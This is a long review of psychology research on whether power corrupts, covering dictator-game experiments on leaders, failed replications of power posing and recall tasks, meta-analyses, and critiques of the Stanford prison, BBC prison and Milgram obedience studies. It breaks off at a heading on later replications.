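Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people act, whether the available action is to give or to take. This fits the approach-inhibition theory better than Acton's view. Returning points also helped preserve the giver's own chance of a prize, so the generosity wasn't purely selfless. The experiment also used the recall task, so Sturm and Antonakis's worry about demand effects applies here too.

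Power and status may also have different effects on how fairly people treat others. Sturm and Antonakis report that Blader and Chen (2012) found that people with more status treated others more fairly, while people with more power treated them less fairly. Blader and Chen found the effect of power only in people who were not already inclined to care about others. Since promotion usually brings both power and status, it could make someone treat colleagues more or less fairly overall.

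### Leaders with real money

Sturm and Antonakis trace many of these problems to definitions. They compared 23 definitions of power, and by their count only three contain every element of their own: discretion, means and the enforcement of one's will. The definition used by Galinsky and colleagues is one of the three, but a student in front of a fan has no discretion over anyone and no means of making anyone do anything. Sturm and Antonakis add that even if recalled power and real power had the same effects, this would not show that the recall results were genuine.

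They recommend using the dictator game from economics, in which one person decides how to split money with another who has no say. Researchers can change how many people the "dictator" affects and what choices are available, without mentioning power. Antonakis had already helped design such a study, so the critique is partly an argument for his own approach. Bendahan and colleagues ran the study as two experiments with students at a Swiss business school.

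In the first, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one anonymous decision affecting followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could give up 10 points to help their followers, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, and some could also take 150 points and reduce the followers' combined points by 180. An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option took more than the default. The figure was 61% with three followers and no extra option, 59% with one follower and the extra option, and 78% with three followers and the extra option. Leaders earned about $15.60 on average for roughly 15 minutes, which is not a trivial sum for students.

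The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds, divided into three stages, in a single session. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do. About 81% said the leader would choose the default split, 16% said the generous one, and 3% said the leader would take more. The researchers announced these results, so every leader knew what people expected. Any wish to please the experimenters would therefore have pushed all the leaders towards restraint.

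All leaders began with one follower. The researchers then gave 72 of them more power twice, while the other 96 continued as before. The table shows the payouts these 72 leaders could choose from in each round, converted to dollars. The first amount goes to the leader and the second to each follower.

| Stage | Followers | Default | Generous | Selfish | Very selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2.00 / $1.40 | $1.80 / $1.80 | $3.00 / $0.20 | Not available |
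| 2 | 3 | $2.00 / $1.40 | $1.80 / $1.80 | $3.00 / $1.00 | Not available |
| 3 | 3 | $2.00 / $1.40 | $1.80 / $1.80 | $3.00 / $1.00 | $5.00 / $0.20 |

Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing a selfish option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Some leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take more. Of these, 47% of those without extra power never took more in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who had gained it. Even without extra power, more than half of these leaders broke their own rule at least once.

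Extra power increased selfish choices more than twice as steeply among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. But the researchers measured testosterone levels rather than assigning them, so a related trait could explain the difference.

Bendahan and colleagues interpret the results as power reducing the discomfort of breaking a norm, but the payoffs allow other explanations. When a leader gained two followers, the selfish option still paid an extra $1, but each follower lost 40 cents instead of $1.20. A leader who wants to avoid badly hurting any one person could therefore choose the selfish option more often without feeling any differently about the norm. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it to stealing from taxpayers, where each victim loses little. Keeping the loss per follower the same would have required a larger gain for the leader, so the experiment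 would have tested greed as well as power.

The last stage has a similar problem, because the new option paid an extra $3 instead of $1. Most of the change occurred at this stage, while the rise after leaders gained followers was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. To deal with both problems, Bendahan and colleagues suggest keeping the choices involving one follower the same while the leader gains power over other people. If the leader then treated that follower worse, neither a larger payoff nor a smaller harm could explain it.

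We also don't know how powerful these leaders felt, because the researchers didn't ask them, to avoid giving away the purpose of the study. Instead, they asked 90 other people to judge the situations. These people thought that leaders with more followers and options would feel more powerful, but the leaders themselves may have felt differently. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) tests a different mechanism and reports suggestive evidence that power over others makes people more self-interested by making their moral reasoning less principled.

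Of all these methods, control over real money comes closest to giving someone a real, unchecked ability to act. The followers were real people who lost real money and couldn't refuse or retaliate. But the leaders could only choose from a short list of options, their power lasted for one session, and they had neither sought it nor risked losing it.

Everyone in the experiments was anonymous and nobody risked punishment, so leaders with little power were just as unchecked as leaders with a lot. The experiments therefore show how people who already face no consequences behave when they gain power, but not what happens when consequences disappear. Bendahan and colleagues propose adding a known chance of detection, with heavy losses for leaders who are found out, which would let researchers vary power and impunity separately.

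## Whether the power findings replicate

Many experiments on power are small, and many try to make people feel powerful with a task that lasts a few minutes. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have repeated several of them with more participants. Some well-known results did not replicate, but at least one did. A meta-analysis of more than 800 samples concluded that the approach-inhibition theory is well supported.

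### Power posing

In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published the experiment that made power posing famous. They randomly assigned 42 people to hold either expansive poses, which take up a lot of space, or contracted ones. People who had held expansive poses reported feeling more powerful and were more likely to take a small gamble. Saliva samples showed that they also had higher testosterone, a hormone linked to dominance, and lower cortisol, which rises under stress. Cuddy later gave a TED talk about this research and promised that expansive postures could "significantly change the way your life unfolds" (Fortune, 2016).

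The experiment could change only felt power, and it was very small. With 21 people in each group, the effect it could reliably detect, in standard deviations, was about

$$d \approx (2.02 + 0.85)\sqrt{\frac{2}{21}} \approx 0.89$$

The square root, about 0.31, is the standard error, or how far the measured difference would typically stray from the true one by chance. A result counts as a detection only if it exceeds 2.02 standard errors, or about 0.62. For 80% of studies to detect an effect, the usual standard for reliable detection, the true effect has to be another 0.85 standard errors higher, or about 0.89. That would be a very large effect for a pose held for a minute or two. If the true effect were 0.2, a study this size would detect it only about one time in ten.

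Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 participants, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who held expansive poses again said they felt more powerful, but neither their gambling nor their hormone levels changed. *Power Posing* (2015), a post on the blog Data Colada by the behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn, showed that the new data were inconsistent with expansive poses raising risk-taking by more than 0.06 standard deviations. The original study would have had a 5.6% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

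The two experiments differed. In Ranehill's, for instance, participants held the poses for longer, and the experimenters did not know which pose each participant had held. The original researchers suggested that the poses may have failed because the new participants had been told that poses could influence behaviour. Joe and Uri pointed out that, if so, watching the TED talk would stop power posing from working.

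On 25 September 2016 Carney posted a statement, which Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reproduces in full, saying that she no longer believed the power pose effects were real. She wrote that in the 2010 study the team tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and excluded five of them, leaving 42. They checked the results along the way, which she said had seemed at the time like a way to save money. Checking after each batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of finding a non-existent effect from one in twenty to about one in ten.

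She described other problems too. One statistical test of the gambling result gave a *p*-value of .052 and another gave .05, and the team reported the smaller. (A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and .05 is the usual cut-off.) Participants who gambled learned immediately whether they had won $2. Winning can raise testosterone, so the hormone result might have come from the gamble rather than the pose. The team had also asked many questions about feeling powerful but reported only the ones that "worked", so the original evidence was weak even for this effect, the only one that Ranehill and colleagues reproduced.

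### Two readings of the same literature

In reply to Ranehill and colleagues, the original authors listed 33 published studies that supported effects of posture. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) tested whether selective publication alone could explain these results. They used a p-curve, which is the distribution of the significant *p*-values. If an effect does not exist, a few studies will still find one by chance, and their *p*-values will be spread evenly between 0 and .05. If an effect is real, the values will cluster near zero. For example, when studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 72% of the significant *p*-values should be below .01 and only 4% above .04.

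Simmons and Simonsohn found 24 usable results, a quarter of which had p-values between .04 and .05. They estimated that the studies' average chance of detecting an effect was 5%, which is what one would expect if poses did nothing, with an upper limit of 14%. They conclude that studies of this size could not have detected any effect that poses might have, though they do not claim that the effect is exactly zero.

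This analysis left out feelings of power, which the authors regard as a manipulation check. When they analysed seven results on feelings of power separately, the curve pointed to a real effect but narrowly missed significance.

Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse (2018) then analysed 55 studies and concluded that the evidence for posture effects was strong. Joe, Leif and Uri (2017) report in *Outliers* that 34 of these studies came from the set Joe and Uri had already examined. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an effect of power posing, because Cuddy and her colleagues count feelings of power as one. Their conclusions about behaviour differ much less. The British Psychological Society noted that Cuddy's new analysis did not support claims that posing makes people take more risks or perform better in interviews.

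The p-curve method is also in dispute. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* criticises p-curves in general and uses the power-posing argument as an example. In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025) accepts that the method can have the four undesirable properties its critics describe, but denies that they matter in practice.

New data are more informative than either p-curve. In 2017, the journal *Comprehensive Results in Social Psychology* published several preregistered studies of power posing. The researchers committed to a procedure and analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the best result. Carney commented on the plans. Mind Matters' *Fake It ‘til You Make It* (2021) reports that these studies found modest effects on feelings of power but no evidence of changes in hormones or behaviour.

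In *The State of the Science*, Cuddy defends what remains of her own findings, but concedes that four studies failed to reproduce the hormone results and nine experiments failed to reproduce the gambling result. She now makes no claims about hormones, because commercial laboratories have given very different readings from the same saliva samples. Unreliable readings could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one, so this weakens the failed replications as well as the original result. The claim about hormones is therefore left without good evidence.

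Cuddy's strongest evidence concerns feelings of power. A combined analysis of six preregistered studies found a reliable effect on these feelings. Cuddy quotes an article, co-authored by Carney after her 2016 statement, that calls this result a surprise. A later meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants also found the effect. Cuddy also says that the larger meta-analyses support effects on behaviour, and she lists experiments on pain tolerance, creativity and willingness to act. But several of these experiments date from 2011 to 2013, when small samples and flexible analysis were common, and pooling studies does not remove their biases.

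Even the effect on feelings is hard to interpret, because most of the studies had no neutral group. *A Negative Effect of a Contractive Pose is not Evidence* argues that the difference may therefore come from slouching rather than from expansive poses. Cuddy acknowledges that in a meta-analysis of 73 studies, the contrast between neutral and contracted postures seemed to account for more of the effect than the contrast between neutral and expansive ones. Schaerer and colleagues found that other research on power also lacked neutral groups.

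Demand effects are the other weakness. Simmons and Simonsohn note that people who are asked how powerful they feel just after being told to slouch for two minutes can guess what the experimenter expects. They may also be rating the pose rather than their own feelings. Preregistration and larger samples don't solve this problem, because participants can make the same guess in every replication.

### Remembering power

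The recall task, in which people write about a time they had power over someone, has had fewer large replications than power posing. Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that making people feel powerful improved their performance by 0.71 standard deviations at golf and 0.73 at darts. These are very large effects for a short writing exercise, but the estimates were imprecise. The plausible range for golf ran from 0.03, which is almost no improvement, to 1.38.

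*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 73 students recalled either a time they had power over someone or an ordinary interaction from the day before, then took eight putts from 150 centimetres. Those who recalled having power holed 4.25 putts on average, and the others holed 4.05. The students did better than the participants in the original study, so the researchers doubled the distance in case the task had been too easy. The averages were then 2.31 and 1.71, a larger gap but still small enough to be due to chance.

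Two online experiments used mirror tracing, in which people trace a shape while seeing their movements inverted. The average effect across these and the golf experiments, which had 603 participants in total, was 0.09, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.22. That would move an average player from the 50th percentile to the 54th, whereas the original estimate implied a move to the 76th. Adding the original data raised the estimate to 0.19. The fifth experiment tested how many words people could make from a set of letters and also found no clear difference.

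Each experiment alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set a minimum of 33 people per group in the golf experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting the original effect of 0.71. A study that size would miss a true effect of 0.2 nearly nine times in ten. Only the combined result makes a large effect implausible, and it does not rule out a small one.

The writing task may not have made people feel powerful. In the first experiment, independent raters scored the power essays 5.43 out of 8 for how much power they described, and the control essays 1.25. But when participants rated how much in charge they had felt, the groups barely differed (3.53 and 3.27 out of 5). Cusack and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing only the people whose ratings matched their group. The gap in felt power was then very large, but the gap in putting was still small (4.35 against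 3.95) and could easily have been due to chance. This comparison is weaker evidence than the full experiment because selecting people by their answers undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

The rating also asked about the event participants had described, not how they felt at that moment. Someone can remember being in charge at a summer job without feeling powerful while putting. Participants also answered the question after they had putted. Cusack and colleagues found that earlier studies that asked it straight after the writing task reported very large differences, averaging 2.5 standard deviations. Their own experiments, which asked it at the end, averaged 0.4. If the difference fades that quickly, the task may have little influence on anything measured even a few minutes later.

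Many experiments on selfishness and dishonesty use the same recall task as the putting experiments, so they also depend on that task making people feel powerful. The putting results don't show whether power corrupts.

### Does the memory have to come easily?

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, offered a general explanation for why recall experiments might fail. People who easily remember having power may conclude that they are powerful, while those who struggle to think of an example may conclude that they are not. If so, the recall task should work only for people who find it easy.

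Four online experiments tested whether the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. In two of them, recalling power had no clear overall effect. One asked 146 people how quickly they would comply if their landlord wanted them to move out, and the other asked 100 people how acceptable it would be to speed to an appointment. In both, among people who found the memory easy to retrieve, those who had recalled having power were more defiant or more tolerant of speeding. Among those who found it hard, the difference tended to go in the opposite direction.

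These experiments asked people how easy they had found the task, after measuring the outcome, instead of assigning them an easy or hard version. People who remember having power easily may differ in many ways from people who don't, including how often they have been in charge. To address this, the fourth experiment randomly assigned 202 people to recall either two examples or eight. With two examples, people who recalled having power reported more confidence than those who recalled lacking it (5.26 against 4.09 on a 7-point scale). With eight, the scores were nearly equal (4.76 and 4.62). This is the best evidence for the theory, but it concerns confidence, while the evidence on unethical conduct comes from the 100 people who judged an imaginary speeding driver.

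Lammers and colleagues also use the fourth experiment to answer the objection about demand effects. People who had to write eight examples should have been the most likely to guess the study's purpose, yet power affected them least. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest version of the objection, but participants who struggled to find eight examples might have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel less confident.

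The theory also doesn't easily explain failures in ordinary samples. In the speeding experiment, people on average rated the recall task as fairly easy, about 5 out of 7, and at that level recalling power still had no clear effect. If the task works only for people who find it easier than that, many published successes become harder to explain.

### Power and concern for reputation

If powerful people are hard to punish, they may worry less about what others think of them, and powerless people may worry more. Three preregistered experiments tested this idea, each with a control group and about 300 participants before exclusions.

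In the first experiment, students did the recall task online. Those who had recalled having power rated their sense of power at 4.50 out of 7, against 4.52 in the control group. The second experiment instead used word puzzles whose solutions related to dominance or subordination, but these did not change how powerful people felt either, so neither experiment could test the idea. Heller and Ullrich had already published a similar failure of the recall task in 2017.

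In the third experiment, the researchers asked for much more detail about the memory and worded the questions to refer clearly to the present. People who had recalled having power now felt more powerful than the control group (4.77 against 4.37), but recalling powerlessness still had no clear effect. Concern for reputation was almost the same in all three groups, at 5.10, 5.00 and 4.99. How easily people remembered the event made no difference to how powerful the task made them feel, which counts against the theory of Lammers and colleagues.

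These results suggest that a demanding enough task can make people feel somewhat more powerful, but that this does not make them care less about their reputation. The experiments did not test what happens when other people really cannot punish someone. Participants gained no protection from punishment, so they had no reason to change their minds about how much a bad reputation would harm them.

### Wealth and conduct

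Wealth gives people control over resources, so the claim that richer people behave less ethically is closely related to the claims about power. Piff and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies supporting it. In two, observers at California road junctions found that drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians.

The statistician and psychologist Gregory Francis objected that these results were too consistent. If each of seven studies has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, the probability that all seven detect it is $0.6^7$, or about 3%. Uniform success across studies of modest size therefore suggests that some failures went unreported or that the researchers had too much freedom in their analysis.

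Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested a related claim in a field experiment by delivering letters to the wrong homes. Richer households were substantially more likely to forward them. This was not a direct replication, because it measured a kindness rather than dangerous behaviour such as cutting off a pedestrian. Richer people may also have had more time, or fewer worries to distract them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for wealth to make people less considerate.

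### What the pooled studies measured

However, the largest summary of the evidence, *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, found the theory well supported. This meta-analysis, led by Tyler Sabey, combined 1,712 results from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less restraint, and these associations were larger than the ones with threat and inhibition. The paper also concluded that power affects behaviour largely through emotion, and less through attention and thinking.

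The theory could be right even if power does not make people worse. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* quotes Sabey comparing power to caffeine, because it strengthens tendencies people already have. In his review, people with power were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to behave aggressively and make risky decisions. This is closer to Guinote's view, that power makes people pursue their existing goals harder, than to Acton's, that power tends to corrupt.

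The finding that power affects behaviour through emotion is also uncertain. Statistical models can show that the data fit this order, but similar correlations could arise if emotion came first. For example, a good mood may lead people both to rate their own power more highly and to act more boldly.

Wei and Jiao's smaller meta-analysis gives more detail about behaviour. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. The values below are adjusted for imprecise measurement.

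| Kind of power | Behaviour | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | Approach | 154 | 0.233 |
| Felt | Inhibition | 63 | −0.160 |
| Objective | Approach | 39 | 0.093 |
| Objective | Inhibition | 5 | 0.088 |

A correlation of 0.233 means differences in felt power could account for about 5% of the differences in approach behaviour. Objective power, such as rank or a chief executive's control over the board, was much more weakly related to approach behaviour.

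Wei and Jiao divided approach behaviour into constructive forms, such as speaking up and innovating, and harmful ones, such as cheating, aggression and corruption. Power correlated at least as strongly with the constructive forms as with the harmful ones. With felt and objective power combined, the average correlation was 0.213 for constructive behaviour and 0.192 for harmful behaviour after the adjustment for measurement, and 0.180 and 0.113 before it.

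The category of inhibition is just as mixed. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), a preprint of the same work, includes silence and withdrawal in it, but also helping, donating and other altruistic acts. Powerful people were clearly less silent and withdrawn (−0.237) but only slightly less altruistic (−0.074), and the difference in altruism was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues likewise found no overall effect of induced power on helpfulness.

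The correlation between power and approach also varies widely around its average. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.51, so in some groups or settings people with more power probably show less approach behaviour.

### The surprising result about real positions

Wei and Jiao's finding that objective power directly increases inhibition is the one most relevant to office-holders. They calculated it by splitting the overall relationship into two parts. People in higher positions felt more powerful, and people who felt powerful were less inhibited, which together gave an indirect effect of −0.089. But the overall correlation between position and inhibition in this analysis was positive, at 0.077. The direct part therefore has to make up the difference:

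$$0.077 - (-0.089) = 0.166$$

The authors interpret this as the effect of having authority without feeling it. For example, a newly promoted manager who still feels like a junior employee might remain cautious. Altruism may also play a part, alongside the duties and scrutiny that come with real positions. The authors count altruism as inhibition, so some of the result might mean only that people in senior positions help others more.

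None of these explanations deserves much confidence yet, because the figure of 0.077 comes from only five results. One way to test whether unpublished studies could overturn a finding is to calculate how many missing null results would make it non-significant. Wei and Jiao consider a finding safe if that number is higher than ten more than five times the number of results, which is 35 here, but they report only 15. They acknowledge that having so few studies may make the conclusion unreliable.

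Wei and Jiao's distinction between felt and objective power is also imprecise. They classified questionnaires, recall tasks and role-playing experiments all as felt power, so a student appointed manager, with control over a bonus, is in the same category as a student remembering a summer job. Most of their evidence on objective power comes from comparing people who already hold different positions, so selection into those positions could explain part of the results.

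### How both can be true

A meta-analysis can be favourable while large replications fail because the two often test different things. If confident people rate themselves as powerful and also speak up a lot, surveys of employees will find a correlation between felt power and boldness, and combining a thousand of them will measure it very precisely. An experiment tests whether making someone feel more powerful for ten minutes makes them bolder, and it can find no effect even if the correlation is real.

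Selective publication can create the same disagreement among experiments. Simmons and Simonsohn describe a simulation in which the true effect was zero and each group had 5 to 35 people. The studies that found a significant result by chance reported an average effect of 0.72. Trim-and-fill, a common correction for publication bias, reduced this only to 0.70. Wei and Jiao relied on trim-and-fill when their results failed the test for missing studies. They also searched for unpublished dissertations, which is a better safeguard because it brings in some studies that found nothing. But dissertation writers can also be selective about which analyses they report.

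Combining data from a quarter of a million people makes random error tiny, but any bias the studies share stays in the average. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with preregistered replications of the same effects across many laboratories. The meta-analyses gave estimates almost three times as large on average, and statistical corrections did little to close the gap. That ratio may not apply to research on power, but it is a good reason to treat the pooled correlations as upper estimates.

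Variation between studies is a third reason. Opposite effects on caring and self-interested people, like those Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh found, could cancel out in one replication but not in another. But researchers can blame any failed replication on some unmeasured difference between samples, so this explanation is worth accepting only if they predict the difference beforehand and then find it in a new sample. The suggestion about ease of recall did badly on this test in the reputation experiment.

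Some claims fit both kinds of evidence. People who feel powerful tend to be bolder, in both constructive and harmful ways. Posture changes people's reports of how powerful they feel, although part of this effect may be politeness towards the experimenter, and slouching may matter more than standing tall. The evidence no longer supports the claims that a pose changes hormones or makes people gamble, or that recalling a time when they had power greatly improves people's physical skill. The recall task itself does not work reliably, so a small experiment that used it is weak evidence about dishonesty or selfishness, whatever its result.

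These failures cast less doubt on experiments that give people real control. Bendahan and colleagues studied leaders who divided real money, so the results do not depend on whether a memory or a pose made people feel powerful. But the success of other studies does not confirm these results. They need direct replications, with new leaders facing the same payoffs.

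## The prison and obedience studies

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments could cost a follower a dollar or so per round. Two much older research projects seemed to give people far more serious power. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, participants believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison study of 1971, students guarded other students in a mock prison. In both projects, the people with power were taking instructions from researchers, so neither shows what people do when they answer to nobody. Textbooks have nevertheless often presented both as proof that ordinary people turn cruel when a situation allows it.

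### The Stanford prison

In *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo set out to test whether prisons are brutal because of the kind of people in them. They advertised for men to take part in a study of "prison life" for $15 a day. From 75 replies they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Ten prisoners and eleven guards eventually took part.

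The prison was a basement corridor in the psychology building. Local police arrested the prisoners at home, and the researchers dressed them in numbered smocks and put a chain around one ankle. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, partly to make them feel anonymous, and went home after each eight-hour shift. The researchers asked them to keep a "reasonable degree of order", forbade physical violence and, by their own account, left the rest to the guards. Zimbardo acted as superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden.

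The prisoners rebelled on the second day and the guards put the rebellion down. The guards lengthened roll calls from about ten minutes to, in some cases, several hours. In 25 filmed incidents, guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. The researchers released five prisoners early, four for severe distress and one for a stress-related rash. They had planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks but stopped it after six days. Simply Psychology's *Zimbardo Stanford Prison Experiment* gives much of the credit for ending it to Christina Maslach, a recent Stanford PhD who came to interview the participants and told Zimbardo that what he was doing to them was terrible.

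The counts of threats and insults are less reliable than they seem because the researchers tended to film the dramatic moments. They also admitted that they became too involved to be objective. They judged that at least a third of the guards became far more aggressive than one would expect in a simulation, while others were strict but fair and a few hardly used their power.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the guards were crueller people than the prisoners. It cannot show which part of being a guard mattered, since the guards had control over prisoners, wore anonymous uniforms, worked in a group and had a sense of what the researchers wanted. The guards also influenced one another. If one domineering guard led the others on his shift to act as he did, their behaviour was not independent evidence, so the study is closer to a single observation of one prison than to 21 observations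 of individuals.

### What the researchers told the guards

Recordings in Zimbardo's archive at Stanford show that the guards had some prompting to be cruel, although he maintained for decades that they became cruel without any. At the orientation meeting, he told them that they could create boredom, fear and a sense of powerlessness in the prisoners. Jaffe later took aside John Mark, a guard who was hanging back, and told him that every guard had to be "tough".

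Jaffe asked Mark to be harsh for the sake of prison reform. He explained that the researchers wanted to show the world what happens when guards behave harshly, and that for this "we have to have Guards who behave that way" (Reicher, Haslam and Van Bavel, 2018, *Time to change the story*). Mark kept resisting, although Jaffe used words such as "we" and "us" 57 times in this short conversation, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, by the same three psychologists.

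*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), by the historian Thibault Le Texier, draws on the experiment's archive and interviews with former participants. It argues that the guards knew what results the researchers hoped for and did not realise they were being studied themselves. The original report partly supports this, since it mentions that the guards generally thought the study was about the prisoners. Le Texier also found that the study borrowed from a mock prison that Zimbardo's students had run a few months earlier, which makes it harder to believe that the guards invented the regime themselves.

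Zimbardo (2018), in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, replied that asking guards to be firm is mild compared with the pressure on real prison officers, and that nobody told them to be brutal. He pointed out that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, despite Jaffe's request, and that this changed after the rebellion. Some abuse also went well beyond what the researchers had asked for. On the fifth night, guards made prisoners simulate sex. David Eshelman, the guard who led this, later said he had modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*.

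Zimbardo also argued that because some guards stayed kind throughout, the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative. This is a fair reply to the claim that the instructions fully explain the cruelty. But all the guards also had the same role and power, so by the same reasoning those don't fully explain it either.

The recordings also show that guards at Stanford were accountable to a superintendent and a warden, who watched them and corrected them when they were too soft. This changes what kind of evidence the study provides, since accountability to people who want guards to be tough can make conduct worse.

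### The BBC prison

In December 2001 Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam set up a different mock prison in a London film studio, and the BBC filmed it for television. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) reports that they selected 15 men from 332 applicants, sorted them into groups of three with similar scores on traits such as authoritarianism, and picked one man at random from each group to be a guard. The guards had the keys, better food and an isolation cell, and they could put prisoners on bread and water. The researchers banned violence but gave the guards no guidance on how to keep order.

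These guards were reluctant to use their power and could not agree on how to run the prison. At first the prisoners tried to earn promotion, because the researchers had announced that one of them might become a guard. After one was promoted on the third day, the others had no further chance of promotion and began to work together. When one of them threw his plate to the floor and demanded better food, some guards wanted to punish him and others wanted to make concessions. On the sixth evening, prisoners broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, which ended the regime.

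The participants then formed a self-governing commune, which was in trouble within two days. Four men planned a new and much harsher hierarchy, and the others became more willing to accept it. Reicher and Haslam conclude that power does not automatically produce tyranny, and that people become willing to accept tyranny when their groups fail. The first half of the study is quite good evidence for the first claim, because one clear exception is enough to refute the view that power always produces tyranny. The evidence for the second claim comes from a single commune.

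Zimbardo dismissed the BBC study as reality television. The men knew that their families and colleagues would see them on national television, which gave the guards a strong reason not to be cruel. The guards may have held back because of this audience rather than because they failed to identify with their role. The researchers had also selected unusually well-adjusted men and intervened during the study. Neither prison study therefore shows what guards would do with nobody watching.

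A third study, run in Australia by Lovibond and colleagues in 1979, compared several prison regimes. Zimbardo cites it because a standard custodial regime produced hostility. Reicher and Haslam cite it because the prison was much less hostile when the researchers had trained guards to respect prisoners and involve them in decisions. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the rules and expectations attached to a role strongly affect how people behave in it.

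The two sides later issued a joint statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018). They call both prisons "one-trial demonstration studies", attribute what happened to a mixture of roles, leadership, group identity and individual differences, and say they have no definitive evidence of fraud by any signatory. The evidence supports a fairly modest conclusion. Screened, apparently normal young men can become cruel within days when they have power over others and their superiors encourage toughness, but assigning someone the role of guard is not enough to make him cruel. With so few prison experiments, nobody can say how often such cruelty occurs.

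### Milgram's experiments

Milgram's experiments are easier to interpret, because he tested hundreds of people one at a time and changed the procedure systematically. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reports the results for 40 men from around New Haven, who were paid $4.50 each to take part in what Milgram called a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The machine, which delivered no shocks to the learner, had 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond.

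At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped responding. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously. Students whom Milgram had asked to predict the outcome expected about 1% to reach 450 volts.

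He later changed one feature at a time and published the full series in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). These are some of the results:

| Situation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, teacher hears his protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
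| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | About one in five |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 of 20 |
| Someone else presses the switch, and the teacher only assists | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Teacher chooses the level of every shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row matters most for the question of power. Those teachers had as much control over the learner as anyone else in the series, and the experimenter had made it clear that they could use any switch. Yet 38 of the 40 never went above 150 volts. Most of the men in the first experiment therefore went to 450 volts because the experimenter told them to, not because they had power over a victim.

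In the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, participants behaved better once the experimenter had left the room, whereas Glaucon would expect them to behave worse. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him over the phone that they were following the procedure. Milgram's experiments mainly show how people act when they can pass responsibility for harm to someone above them, rather than how they act when they escape oversight.

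### Doubts and departures from the script

Milgram kept recordings and questionnaires, which are now at Yale. Gina Perry listened to many of the recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter often departed from the script. He made up new arguments and pressed some people to continue after they should have been free to stop. In some sessions he left the room, supposedly to check on the learner, and came back and said the learner was willing to go on. The percentages in the table therefore partly measure how persistent the experimenter was, and comparisons between versions of the experiment are less exact than they appear.

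Some participants also suspected a trick. In Milgram's follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought he probably was. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and three colleagues drew on unpublished work by Milgram's research assistant and found that people who fully believed in the shocks were less likely to obey. This could mean that many obedient participants knew they were harming nobody. But Milgram asked the question after participants had learned the truth, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts.

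### Later replications

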